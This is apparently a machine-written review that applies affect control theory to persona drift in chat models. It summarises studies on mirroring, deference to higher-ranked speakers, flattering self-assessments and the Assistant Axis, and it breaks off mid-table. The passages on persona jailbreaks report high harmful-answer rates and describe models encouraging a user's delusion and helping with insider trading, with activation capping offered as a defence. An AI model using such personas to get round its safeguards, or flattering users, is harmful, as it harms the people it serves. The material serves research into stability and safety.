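| Share of the human change | Professor's evaluation after yelling | Contribution to deflection | Evaluation of the act needed |
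|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.53 | 4.96 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 1.24 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 1.48 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0% | 1.70 | 0 | 1.8 |

Because deflection is calculated by squaring, a model that registers half of the change has a quarter of the deflection, and one that registers a tenth has a hundredth. At a tenth, the corrective act is barely nicer than the ordinary suggestion (rated 1.8) that the professor would have made anyway. Given the errors in current rating methods, a researcher probably couldn't tell the two acts apart.

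A model like this should behave as if it had a fixed habit. It would not compensate for an insult or take on a new identity because of one, since compensation and relabelling both require deflection. In BayesACT, too, the identity moves by a fraction of the gap between impression and sentiment, so it does not move when there is no gap.

Chat models change during conversations, as the Llama model did when it became a simulated user's romantic companion. If events hardly affect the impressions these same models form, their drift must have a cause outside the theory, such as mirroring the user's tone or following what looks like an instruction.

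The actor also accounts for only three of the nine ratings in deflection. A model could leave the professor's ratings unchanged and still distort those of the act. If yelling took on the professor's evaluation of 1.7, it would be 2.78 points from its usual −1.08 and would add 7.73 to deflection by itself. But the easiest way to reduce that error would be to reinterpret the yelling as something milder, which would give the professor no reason to be nicer afterwards.

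### Whether ratings show what guides replies

The argument about a missing error depends on the assumptions that a model treats its own persona as it treats strangers in a test, and that its ratings reflect whatever shapes its replies. There is evidence against both assumptions, but it is inconclusive.

Research on emotion gives some reason to doubt that models ignore events in general. *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?* (2023) tested GPT models on people's accounts of events in their own lives. The models' answers closely matched how those people interpreted the events and what they felt. A model probably could not do this from the actor's identity alone. However, the models had trouble predicting how intense the emotions were and how people coped with them, which are the parts most similar to measuring deflection and choosing a corrective act.

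A second study, from 2024, found that GPT-4 agreed more closely with people's judgments of other people's emotions than with people's reports of their own emotions. This suggests that models answer rating tasks as an average observer would. A chat model playing a judge takes part in the hearing rather than observing it, so its ratings of other people's hearings may not predict well how it will act in that role.

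Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, compared what models write about a user with what researchers can read from the models' internal activity. They tested three small models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). Each model first generated about 275,000 opening messages from imaginary users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous" or "vicious and lethargic". The traits varied in warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe how people see others.

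Deas and McKeown then showed each model its messages again and asked it to choose between "warm" and "cold", or between "competent" and "incompetent". In one version, the user asked for the model's impression of "me", and in the other, the question was about the author of a text. The table shows how often the answers matched the original traits. Guessing would match about 50 percent of the time.

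| Model | Warmth of "me" | Warmth of the author | Competence of "me" | Competence of the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% | 61.5% | 51.8% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 80.8% | 51.9% | 65.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47.7% | 74.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

When users asked about themselves, the models did at most slightly better than chance because they nearly always gave a flattering answer. Versions without instruction training also did poorly but did not necessarily favour positive answers, so the flattery may come from post-training. If so, asking the practice judge what it thinks of the student would reveal little about any impression that affects its rulings.

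To bypass these answers, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. The best probes identified warmth with 80 to 90 percent accuracy and competence with 75 to 85 percent. Probes worked best around the models' middle layers or somewhat earlier. At most layers, they did better than classifiers that used only the words in the messages, so the probes were probably detecting more than vocabulary.

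Four people compared pairs of messages and chose the warmer or more competent one, to check whether the labels reflected only each model's own idea of what a cold or incompetent person writes. Their choices agreed substantially with the original traits (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The probes also helped predict how the models answered the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. Llama 3.1 405B graded the replies. When a probe indicated a definitely warm user rather than a definitely cold one, the odds of a higher grade were 2.9 times as high for Llama 3.2 1B, 1.6 times for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.1 times for OLMo 2. Replies also contained 50 to 69 percent fewer hedging words when a probe indicated a definitely competent user rather than a definitely incompetent one.

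It is therefore risky to conclude from a model's poor ratings that it lacks the signal. A model can give uninformative answers about a user even when its internal activity distinguishes users well and correlates with differences in its replies. That correlation could still be indirect, because people who write warmly may also ask clearer questions, which are easier to answer well. The analysis controlled only for the length of the message and the reply.

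*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, another of the studies that Tak presented, provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. The researchers located internal patterns that correspond to appraisals, the evaluations of an event that give rise to an emotion. When they altered these patterns directly, the models' text changed in the direction that psychological theory and common sense would predict. So a model's internal evaluation of an event can influence what it writes, whatever ratings it gives.

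Differences between ratings and replies can also be seen without looking inside a model. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* reports a gap between models' independent verdicts and their replies to the user. The user's emotional state widened this gap least for the Llama and Claude models. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that rank can also affect generated conversations, which suggests that models do not always ignore who the recipient is.

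None of these studies measured the impression of oneself that Heise's loop needs. Deas and McKeown's probes detect how a model represents the user, but a judge who wants to stay stern also has to track how he or she currently seems. Warmth is similar to evaluation, and competence partly resembles potency, but nothing in their study corresponds to activity.

A direct test would keep the persona fixed and vary what it has just done. For a professor facing a student, the simplified equation predicts that changing the act's evaluation from −2 to 2, with its potency and activity held constant, raises the professor's evaluation by about 3.0 points. If the professor's evaluation rises by only 0.3 in a model's ratings, the change is about a tenth of the human one, as in the third row of the table on deflection. A researcher could then train a probe to read the persona's evaluation from the model's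 internal activations and see whether it changes by 0.3 or by closer to 3.0.

If the probe moved much more than the ratings, the missing error would be a problem with the questionnaire. If both barely moved, the case against a control loop would be much stronger, at least for that model. The researcher would also have to follow the probe through a whole conversation, because Deas and McKeown studied only opening messages, and a persona usually has to stay stable over more than one message.

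## Whether a persona returns after it drifts

If a chat model controlled its persona the way Heise thought people control theirs, a persona that drifted during a long conversation would return to the character in the system prompt without outside help. Researchers have followed personas through conversations of eight to more than a hundred exchanges, and most of the movement they recorded was instead towards the default Assistant or the other speaker.

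### Drift within eight rounds

In an early experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*). One copy might be told to be very happy, and the other to always reply in French. For each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, such as what a tourist does in London. A short program scored the answer, for example for the probability that it was in French. The test answers did not enter the conversation, so they could not affect it.

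In 200 conversations with another copy of itself, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less and began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen. It could only have picked up the other copy's manner from the messages, so this looks like mirroring.

Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. When such a model produces a word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called attention. In the part of a smaller model that they examined, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This drop accompanies the persona's drift, but that doesn't show that it causes the drift. If the explanation is right, the reference for the persona weakens, like a thermostat gradually losing its setting, and the drift is not a failure to correct errors.

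### Back to the default Assistant

Both models in that experiment date from 2023 or earlier. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and Gaston, the boastful villain of *Beauty and the Beast*. In some dialogues the user asked about the character, such as their favourite book, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added test questions at each cut.

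A judge model rated the characters' knowledge, style and consistency lower as the dialogues went on, especially when the user had tasks to complete. On a personality questionnaire, the characters' scores moved away from their proper values and towards those of the same model without a persona. The researchers also looked for word patterns that distinguished the characters from the default model, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston and "As an AI" for the default, and found 41 percent fewer by the end of the dialogues. Refusals changed too. One model playing Lestat initially answered a question about how to hurt someone, but refused it after 102 rounds. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost some.

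The dialogues fit easily within the models' context windows, so the models still had access to the character descriptions. The users also did not challenge the characters. A request for shortbread hardly disturbs Gaston's identity, so a control loop would have had little to correct and should have kept the persona steady.

BayesACT offers one way to reconcile this result with the theory. A user who asks Gaston for a recipe treats him a little like an assistant, and a helpful answer makes him seem like one. If his identity shifted slightly each time, a hundred such exchanges could relabel him as the Assistant. But the characters also faded when users asked only about the character, and this explanation is weaker there because such questions treat him less like an assistant. A pull toward the model's trained default, or a system prompt that loses influence, would account for both kinds of dialogue.

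A model can also keep describing its persona accurately while acting less and less like it. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona of someone with high, moderate or low ADHD symptoms. Each model talked with a neutral partner about a working day for 18 turns. At three points, it filled in a symptom questionnaire about itself, and three judge models rated the conversation so far on a matching questionnaire for observers. Both questionnaires are scored from 0 to 36.

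| Persona | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 12 | Observers, turn 18 | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High symptoms | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| Moderate symptoms | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Low symptoms | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| No persona | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.79 | 14.9 | 15.3 |

The high and moderate personas moved down and the low persona moved slightly up, all towards the score of a model without a persona, though the low persona had almost no room to move down. The high persona moved only about a fifth of the way to the no-persona score, and the size of its drop varied widely between models. It lost 5.5 points in GPT-5.1 but only 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

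The stable self-reports suggest that the models still had the persona available as a reference, yet they did not correct their behaviour after it drifted. However, self-reports are a poor guide to what shapes behaviour. Models with no persona rated themselves at about 15 points, while observers gave them fewer than two.

The decline slowed from 2.2 points to 1.3 for the high persona, so it might level off well above the default. The ratings probably understate the decline, because the judges read the whole conversation for each rating. If they averaged what they read, the three six-turn stretches would score 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4 on their own, a fall of 6.1 points instead of 3.5. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also suggest that the scores may have fallen because the conversation moved on to topics where symptoms are less visible, and because the neutral partner gave the model little reason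 to show them.

### When the persona's description disappears

A model can stop speaking as its persona when it loses the persona's description. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines a February 2026 incident involving a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent began to refer to Paul as someone else and denied that it could message its user on Discord, the service they were using to talk. Because of a fault, the software sent Paul's description only at the start of a session, so later turns included the conversation but not the description.

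Fraile Navarro tried to reproduce the fault in 40 sessions that contained automated status checks, and the agent failed in some way in 37 of them. With the description present on every turn, it failed in none of 20. Conversation could sometimes maintain the persona without the description. When a chat about Paul's character replaced the status checks, the agent did not go on to treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. Putting the description back worked in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it, including five in which the agent had already begun to treat Paul as someone else.

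The user's protests were much less effective. In the original incident, the agent seemed to become Paul again after the user contradicted it. In the experiments, the same contradiction restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Even an apparent recovery was usually superficial. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had seemingly recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, and the rest answered as Claude. All 17 agents that still had Paul's description answered as Paul.

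Judging these agents by their manner alone would have meant counting many returns to Paul that had not happened. EPA ratings could lead to the same mistake, because Paul and Claude may be equally warm. The results cover one model and one software set-up, but they suggest that Paul's stability came mostly from the system prompt. Without it, the agent usually returned to the default Assistant.

### Towards the other speaker

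In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They converted every reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, which place the reply at a point in a 384-dimensional space. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies landed in a region of this space characteristic of that model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend, so the debate roles had not created the regions. Models vary in how much they influence one another.

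Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, but they did not test whether a conversation pushed away from one would return, as the name implies. Their evidence is that conversations with the same opening ended in similar places, which a fixed habit would also explain.

The researchers then paired different models and calculated how far each had moved from its own usual endpoint towards its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means the whole distance. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Across 17 pairs, the two models ended 23.6 percent closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68 percent closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly farther apart.

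The measure of movement probably exaggerates mirroring. Two runs of one model on the same topic never end in exactly the same place, and the formula counts part of this random difference as movement towards the partner. The models' conversational habits are better evidence of mirroring. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more when they debated it than when they debated copies of themselves.

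In these debates, the assigned side is the closest thing to a persona. Ko and Geiping had the models report their stance after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral from either side, and in some cases a GPT model assigned to oppose a statement came to favour it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned towards support when it had no side to defend, which could explain why its stance held steady.

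Some of the mirroring between models may come from confusion about who said what. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, changed only how the conversation history labelled the speakers, so that each model's messages were labelled as its own and the other model's as its partner's. This reduced drift in three models, and human checkers found no remaining cases of one model echoing the other. Model-to-model conversations without such labels may therefore make personas look less stable than they would be with a human user.

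### Drift as an equilibrium

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, make the most explicit case for a restoring pull. They argue that drift settles at a certain level, which reminders can lower. Their equation for drift at the next turn is

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Dₜ is the drift at turn t, g(Dₜ) is the systematic tendency to drift further or return, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of any reminder. If g is positive when drift is low and negative when it is high, drift fluctuates around an equilibrium.

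D in this equation is the difference between a model's next-word probabilities and GPT-4.1's in the same conversation, rather than deflection. Dongre and colleagues measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A model could therefore have a high D because it writes differently from GPT-4.1, even if it is perfectly faithful to its persona.

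To look for the pull, they fitted a straight line to the changes between turns:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

A negative b means drift tends to fall when it is high. The equilibrium, −a/b, is the level at which the expected change is zero. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pressed for a conversational style and personal anecdotes.

| Model | Reminders | b | Equilibrium | R² |
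|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

All six slopes are negative, but this is weak evidence of a pull, because drift that varied randomly around a fixed average, unrelated to the turn before, would also give a negative slope. The expected next value would always be the average, so the expected change would be the average minus Dₜ, which gives a slope of −1. R² would be 0.5, because half the variation in the change would come from the current value and half from the next. Without reminders, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B come very close to both figures.

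A gradual return would instead give a slope between −1 and 0, because each turn would remove part of the excess drift. A slope below −1 means drift overshoots the equilibrium. At −2.44, each swing would be larger than the last, so the equilibrium would not be stable. That value may be due to chance, because each fit appears to use the seven changes in an eight-turn run, which gives this slope a standard error of about 1.0.

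Even a well-measured pull could have a simpler cause than Heise's loop. In the earlier example, the professor who made only ordinary suggestions after yelling closed about 40 percent of the remaining gap with each one. Habit alone would produce a slope of −0.4 in this case. Dongre and colleagues did not measure sentiments or impressions, so their results cannot distinguish habit from deflection reduction.

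There is better evidence that reminders help. In a second task, models played customers who were shopping or booking flights, each with a fixed goal and manner. Restating the goal at two points reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 percent. It also raised a judge model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their profiles and goals by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. But in the rewriting task, the equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders. Reminders also come from outside the model, so their success does not show that the model corrects itself.

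### A map of personas inside the model

Lu and colleagues looked for drift in the internal activity of the models that played their 275 roles. For each role, they averaged the activity in a middle layer across all the replies that expressed the role, which gave a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these points varied most. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions captured 70 percent of the variation.

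The main direction was very similar in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants near one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans near the other. The default Assistant was almost at the edge on the consultants' side, but it was closer to the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default Assistant's average activity and the average for fully adopted roles. This axis points in nearly the same direction as the main one.

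The axis measures how much a persona resembles the Assistant, which is different from what Osgood's evaluation scale measures. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant. The axis could therefore show that a model playing a stern judge had returned to the Assistant persona, but it might not show that the judge had become kind.

Changing the activity along this axis also changes what the models write. When the researchers asked Qwen 3 32B where it came from while it was playing an economist, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activity away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Pushing the activity towards the Assistant made persona jailbreaks less effective.

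Without such steering, the jailbreaks usually worked. Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm. The three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of these combinations. When the researchers asked the questions without a persona, the rate was 0.5 to 4.5 percent.

To study slower drift, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one such discussion, a user who believed they were awakening the model said their family was worried. Qwen encouraged the belief, and its activity stayed far from the Assistant as the user continued.

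In another conversation, Qwen did return to the Assistant persona. The user told it to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its activity moved away from the Assistant. It moved back when the user asked practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and away again when the user asked about the broker's background. After enough practical questions, its activity was back in the Assistant's normal range. In half of the repeated trials, Qwen then refused to help obtain a fake passport, although it had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests.

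Lu and colleagues interpret this return as evidence of an attractor around the Assistant. But the kind of message also changed, so the return may show only that practical questions get Assistant-like answers. In the broker's case, returning to the Assistant also meant losing the assigned persona, whereas Heise's theory predicts that the broker would become more like a broker again.

### What the latest message predicts

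To find out what moves a persona along the axis, Lu and colleagues used 15,000 user messages to try to predict the model's position in its next reply from the latest message. The message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance (R²) in that position, but only about 10 percent of the variance in how far the position had changed since the previous reply.

The link between the latest message and the reply's position supports mirroring, at least in the broad sense that the reply follows the message's direction. Requests for checklists and technical explanations led to replies near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience led to replies far from it. If the models had been correcting disturbances along this axis, a push away from the Assistant would have made the next reply more Assistant-like than usual.

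The weak link with change does not rule out a restoring pull. A pull would make the change depend on the previous position, so after the same message, a persona that had drifted far would move back more than one that had drifted a little. The analysis leaves out the previous position, so it cannot detect this.

A figure of 10 percent could also easily arise without any pull. Suppose the latest message explains 65 percent of the variation in position and chance explains the rest. Suppose also that the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.55, as they might in a conversation about one subject. The latest message would then explain about 10 percent of the variation in the change in position, even though the previous position had no effect on the new one.

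A fuller test would use both the message and the previous position:

pₜ₊₁ = constant + mₜ + r·pₜ

Here p is the persona's position relative to its usual one, and m is the effect of the user's message. If r is zero, only the latest message matters. If r is between 0 and 1, the persona keeps part of its displacement. If r is negative, it moves past its usual position to the opposite side, as compensation would require. In existing conversations, the simulated users wrote each message in response to the model's last reply, so the effect of the message is hard to separate from the effect of the previous position. Sending the same message to models that had drifted by different amounts would avoid this problem.

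Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *ContextEcho* to study the default Assistant during long coding sessions. They copied a real session at 12 points, asked each copy the same unrelated questions and then discarded it. For comparison, they asked the questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. After the filler, a model asked about its favourite programming language might reply that it had no preferences, while after the real session it might choose Python.

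A judge model scored how Assistant-like the answers were, from 0 to 3. For 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. In a detailed analysis of one model, the gap averaged 0.72 and appeared at all 12 points. It did not shrink over 1,242 turns, and it did not reliably disappear when the software replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary.

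This is evidence against a strong pull back to the default manner, but the coding never stopped, and its constant push could have outweighed a weaker pull. The result also seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models near the Assistant. But the two studies measured different things, and a model that names a favourite language may only have become less formal.

Ding and colleagues also found that shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had comparable effects. Heise's loop depends on who did what to whom, which shuffling would obscure, so this drift probably has a more general cause.

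### Controllers added from outside

Researchers can supply a correction that the model does not make for itself. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which prevents the model's activity from moving too far from the Assistant. At each word, it applies the formula

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − c, 0)

Here h is the model's activity in one layer, and v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1. ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activity along that axis, and c is the cap, the lowest position allowed. If c is 5 and the position is 3, the difference is −2, so the formula moves the activity two units toward the Assistant, to 5. If the position is 7, the difference is 2, so the minimum is zero and nothing changes.

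The researchers set c at the 25th percentile of the positions they recorded for the Assistant and the other roles, which is close to the Assistant's average. They applied the cap to eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama. This reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four tests of other abilities. Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent in its summary. With the cap in place, Qwen still accepted the role of information broker but suggested legal alternatives or refused.

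The cap compares the current position (the perception) with a reference, c, and corrects a mismatch in only one direction, like a thermostat that can heat but not cool. The correction stops exactly at the cap, so there is no compensation. The reference is always the default Assistant, so a cap could weaken a villain or a stern judge that an operator wanted the model to play. The cap would have changed nothing if these models had already been holding their activity at this level.

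Text can also correct a drifted persona. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that reminded the model of its role as an assistant and demonstrated the expected style of answer. This restored the default manner in nearly all the models they measured. Tests with placebo exchanges suggested that the effect was a general reset, so the content of the reminder may not have mattered much.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) built a more complete loop to protect an assigned persona. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated only those turns, which avoids the averaging problem in the earlier study. The researchers used the ratings of the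 first four turns as the reference.

When the persona had drifted too far, a separate model compared the current rating of each symptom with its reference and wrote a correction of two to four sentences. The persona model received this correction only for its next reply. These corrections reduced the rate of drift by 87 percent compared with no intervention. Repeating the whole persona description reduced it by 35 to 38 percent, and a general reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22 to 27 percent. Giving the description or the reminder only after drift appeared worked no better than giving it on a fixed schedule.

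The persona description was in the system prompt throughout, and the models could evidently show the missing behaviour when the instruction named it. They failed to notice the mismatch or act on it on their own. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the corrections targeted the same symptoms that the judges scored. A model could raise its score by mentioning those symptoms more often, without becoming a more convincing student in other ways.

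## Being treated or instructed as someone else

A student who calls the practice judge a favourite aunt is treating the model as someone else. If the student tells the model to play an aunt, that is an instruction to be someone else.

In affect control theory, these pressures should have opposite effects. Treatment changes the impression of the judge but not the sentiment, so the judge should compensate by becoming sterner. An instruction replaces the sentiment. Once the model accepts the instruction, warmth is in character and a stern reply would cause deflection, so turning warm is not a failure of control.

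A persona that receives unusual treatment can resist it by acting more like itself, complement it by taking the role that fits the other party's behaviour (as when someone defers to a commanding stranger), or copy the other party's manner. Affect control theory predicts resistance only when the treatment contradicts the persona's identity. An employee who obeys a boss is complementing the boss, but is also behaving as an employee should.

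### Deferring to a superior

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* studies conversations between personas of unequal rank. It uses 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or justice and lawyer, with about ten pairs of detailed personas for each. Human judges saw a difference in rank in 96.5 percent of the pairs. In some conversations, one persona tried to change the other's mind, and in others, one made an unsafe request. The table shows how often each kind of attempt succeeded.

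| Model | Persuasion by the lower-ranked | Persuasion by the higher-ranked | Unsafe request from the lower-ranked | Unsafe request from the higher-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
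| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

All six models gave way more often to a superior, so they complemented the other party's rank. The differences are small, and people agreed with the GPT-5 model that judged the outcomes in only about four fifths of the conversations they checked. A gap of two points in any one model therefore means little, but all twelve comparisons differ in the same direction, which is stronger evidence.

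Affect control theory would predict this deference, because a teacher who gives way to a principal confirms both identities. But the prompts had already identified both parties to the models, and nobody treated a persona as someone else. To put pressure on the principal's role, the teacher would have to order the principal about. A model could also produce this deference without controlling any impression, having learned from its training text that teachers defer to principals.

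The models' choice of words was less deferential. For each speaker, the researchers counted how many of eight kinds of common word, such as articles and prepositions, it used at a rate closer to its partner's norm than to its own. The Llama, Qwen and Phi models averaged six or seven out of eight, whatever their rank. Lower-ranked speakers copied slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two GPT models averaged about four, halfway between keeping their own style and adopting their partner's.

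The GPT models' use of pronouns did vary with the persona's rank. Among people, leaders tend to use "we" more and "I" less than others do. In GPT-4.1's conversations, words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.32 percent of what lower-ranked personas wrote and 1.66 percent of what higher-ranked personas wrote. For words such as "we" and "our", the figures were 2.94 and 3.66 percent.

Rank mattered most at the start of a conversation. In Qwen's conversations, the gap in persuasion between higher- and lower-ranked partners fell from 5.9 points after five turns to 5.1 after fifteen. An instruction could also override the effect of rank, at least in GPT-5. When told to show no authority bias, GPT-5 was persuaded less than 2 percent of the time by partners of either rank. The instruction did much more than remove the effect of rank, since even lower-ranked partners had persuaded GPT-5 in 15.7 percent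 of cases without it. The same instruction barely narrowed the gap for Llama 3.1 8B, which was still persuaded by 15.8 percent of lower-ranked partners and 20.7 percent of higher-ranked ones.

### Copying the user's personality

Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025), in *Chameleon LLMs*, found more copying than resistance. They ran 1,000 simulated conversations with each of seven chatbots, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini played the user, with one of 100 exaggerated personalities, such as "chronically cynical". The chatbot had a helper's role, such as public relations representative, but no assigned personality. Each side wrote ten messages. Before and after each conversation, the chatbot filled in a questionnaire that scored five personality traits from 10 to 50.

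The chatbots' scores tended to move towards the user's. The average correlation between a user's score and the change in the chatbot's score was 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.34 for conscientiousness, 0.31 for extraversion and 0.27 for imagination. A correlation of 0.38 means the user's agreeableness accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in the chatbot's change, so copying was common but far from complete.

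Emotional stability was an exception, because the chatbots copied it only weakly. But they became more agreeable with less emotionally stable users (a correlation of −0.30). This is complementing, and it is how one would hope a helper would respond to an upset customer.

Most of the change came in the first few exchanges. In 100 longer conversations, Xing and colleagues gave Mistral Small 3 the questionnaire after each of its 30 replies. Extraversion and emotional stability settled within five turns, while conscientiousness kept changing for up to ten. The scores then levelled off instead of returning to where they began. This doesn't rule out a weak pull back toward the starting scores, because the user kept expressing the same personality throughout.

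In 500 conversations, instructing GPT-4o mini to keep its default personality and take no influence from the user did not significantly reduce its copying of the user. An instruction to imitate the user strengthened the copying.

The chatbots, however, had a job but no assigned personality. Such a model resembles a BayesACT agent that starts out unsure of its identity, which should change easily. The simulated users did have assigned personalities, and their scores did not move significantly towards the chatbot's. But the chatbots' starting scores probably varied too little to reveal much influence on the users, so this difference is weak evidence that a clear reference protects a persona.

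The questionnaires are another weakness. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that a persona's description of itself can stay the same while its behaviour changes. Here, a chatbot that has just read a cheerful conversation may describe itself as more cheerful without replying more cheerfully. Xing and colleagues had no human raters check this. They did find similar copying in 600 real conversations with ChatGPT, but GPT-4o mini used the same transcripts to infer the users' personalities and to answer for the chatbot, which could explain why the two sets of scores matched.

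One of their conversations does contain treatment that contradicts an identity. A cynical customer tells a public relations representative that the company's promises mean nothing, and the representative apologises, stresses its commitment and asks for details. A sincere person accused of insincerity might respond this way, but any customer service script would produce the same response. Only a control conversation with a neutral customer could show whether the insult had any effect.

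### Questions that assume a human life

A conversation can imply an identity without any compliments or insults. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model discuss 36 questions that psychologists had devised to make strangers feel close. The questions cover topics such as the speaker's childhood, regrets and relationship with their mother, so they imply that the model is a human with a past.

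The researchers ran 20 conversations with each of nine models, without assigning the models a persona. After 12, 24 and 36 questions, they gave the models 14 psychological questionnaires with 40 scales in total. They counted the scales on which they detected no significant change.

| Model family | Smallest model tested | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 of 40 (8B) | 6 (70B), 7 (405B) |
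| Mixtral | 27 of 40 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) |
| Qwen 2 | 20 of 40 (7B) | 16 (72B) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed, were stable on 7 and 5 scales.

The smaller models seem to have been steadier because they kept the default Assistant persona instead of accepting the human identity that the questions implied. They often answered that they were an AI, or explained friendship or regret in general terms. The larger models seem to have accepted the human identity. They invented memories and feelings, which Choi and colleagues think then shaped later answers. Neither group showed the stability Heise described, in which a persona accepts the conversation and repairs its identity as it goes.

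Giving the models a persona had mixed results. Llama 3.1 405B went from being stable on 7 scales to 16 with outgoing, goal-oriented personas and 10 with empathetic ones, though one sentence in the paper swaps these two figures. GPT-4o was stable on only 2 and 6, respectively. The counts are crude, because a model that answers erratically can look stable when a statistical test fails to detect its changes.

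These models are now more than two years old, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues later found that larger models lost less of an assigned character, which complicates the finding about size. Larger models may be better at playing whatever role the conversation gives them, which would make them less stable without a persona and more stable with one.

### Replacing the reference

The equations show why a persona jailbreak could work on a system that really did control deflection.

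The simplified equation from the praised-villain example gives the persona's evaluation after an act. The values used here are 1.8 for an assistant (as in Shank and colleagues' ratings), −2.0 for a villain, −2.0 for a harmful act and 2.0 for a protective one.

| Persona | Act | Persona's evaluation afterwards | Contribution to deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (1.8) | Harmful | −0.83 | 6.93 |
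| Assistant (1.8) | Protective | 1.65 | 0.02 |
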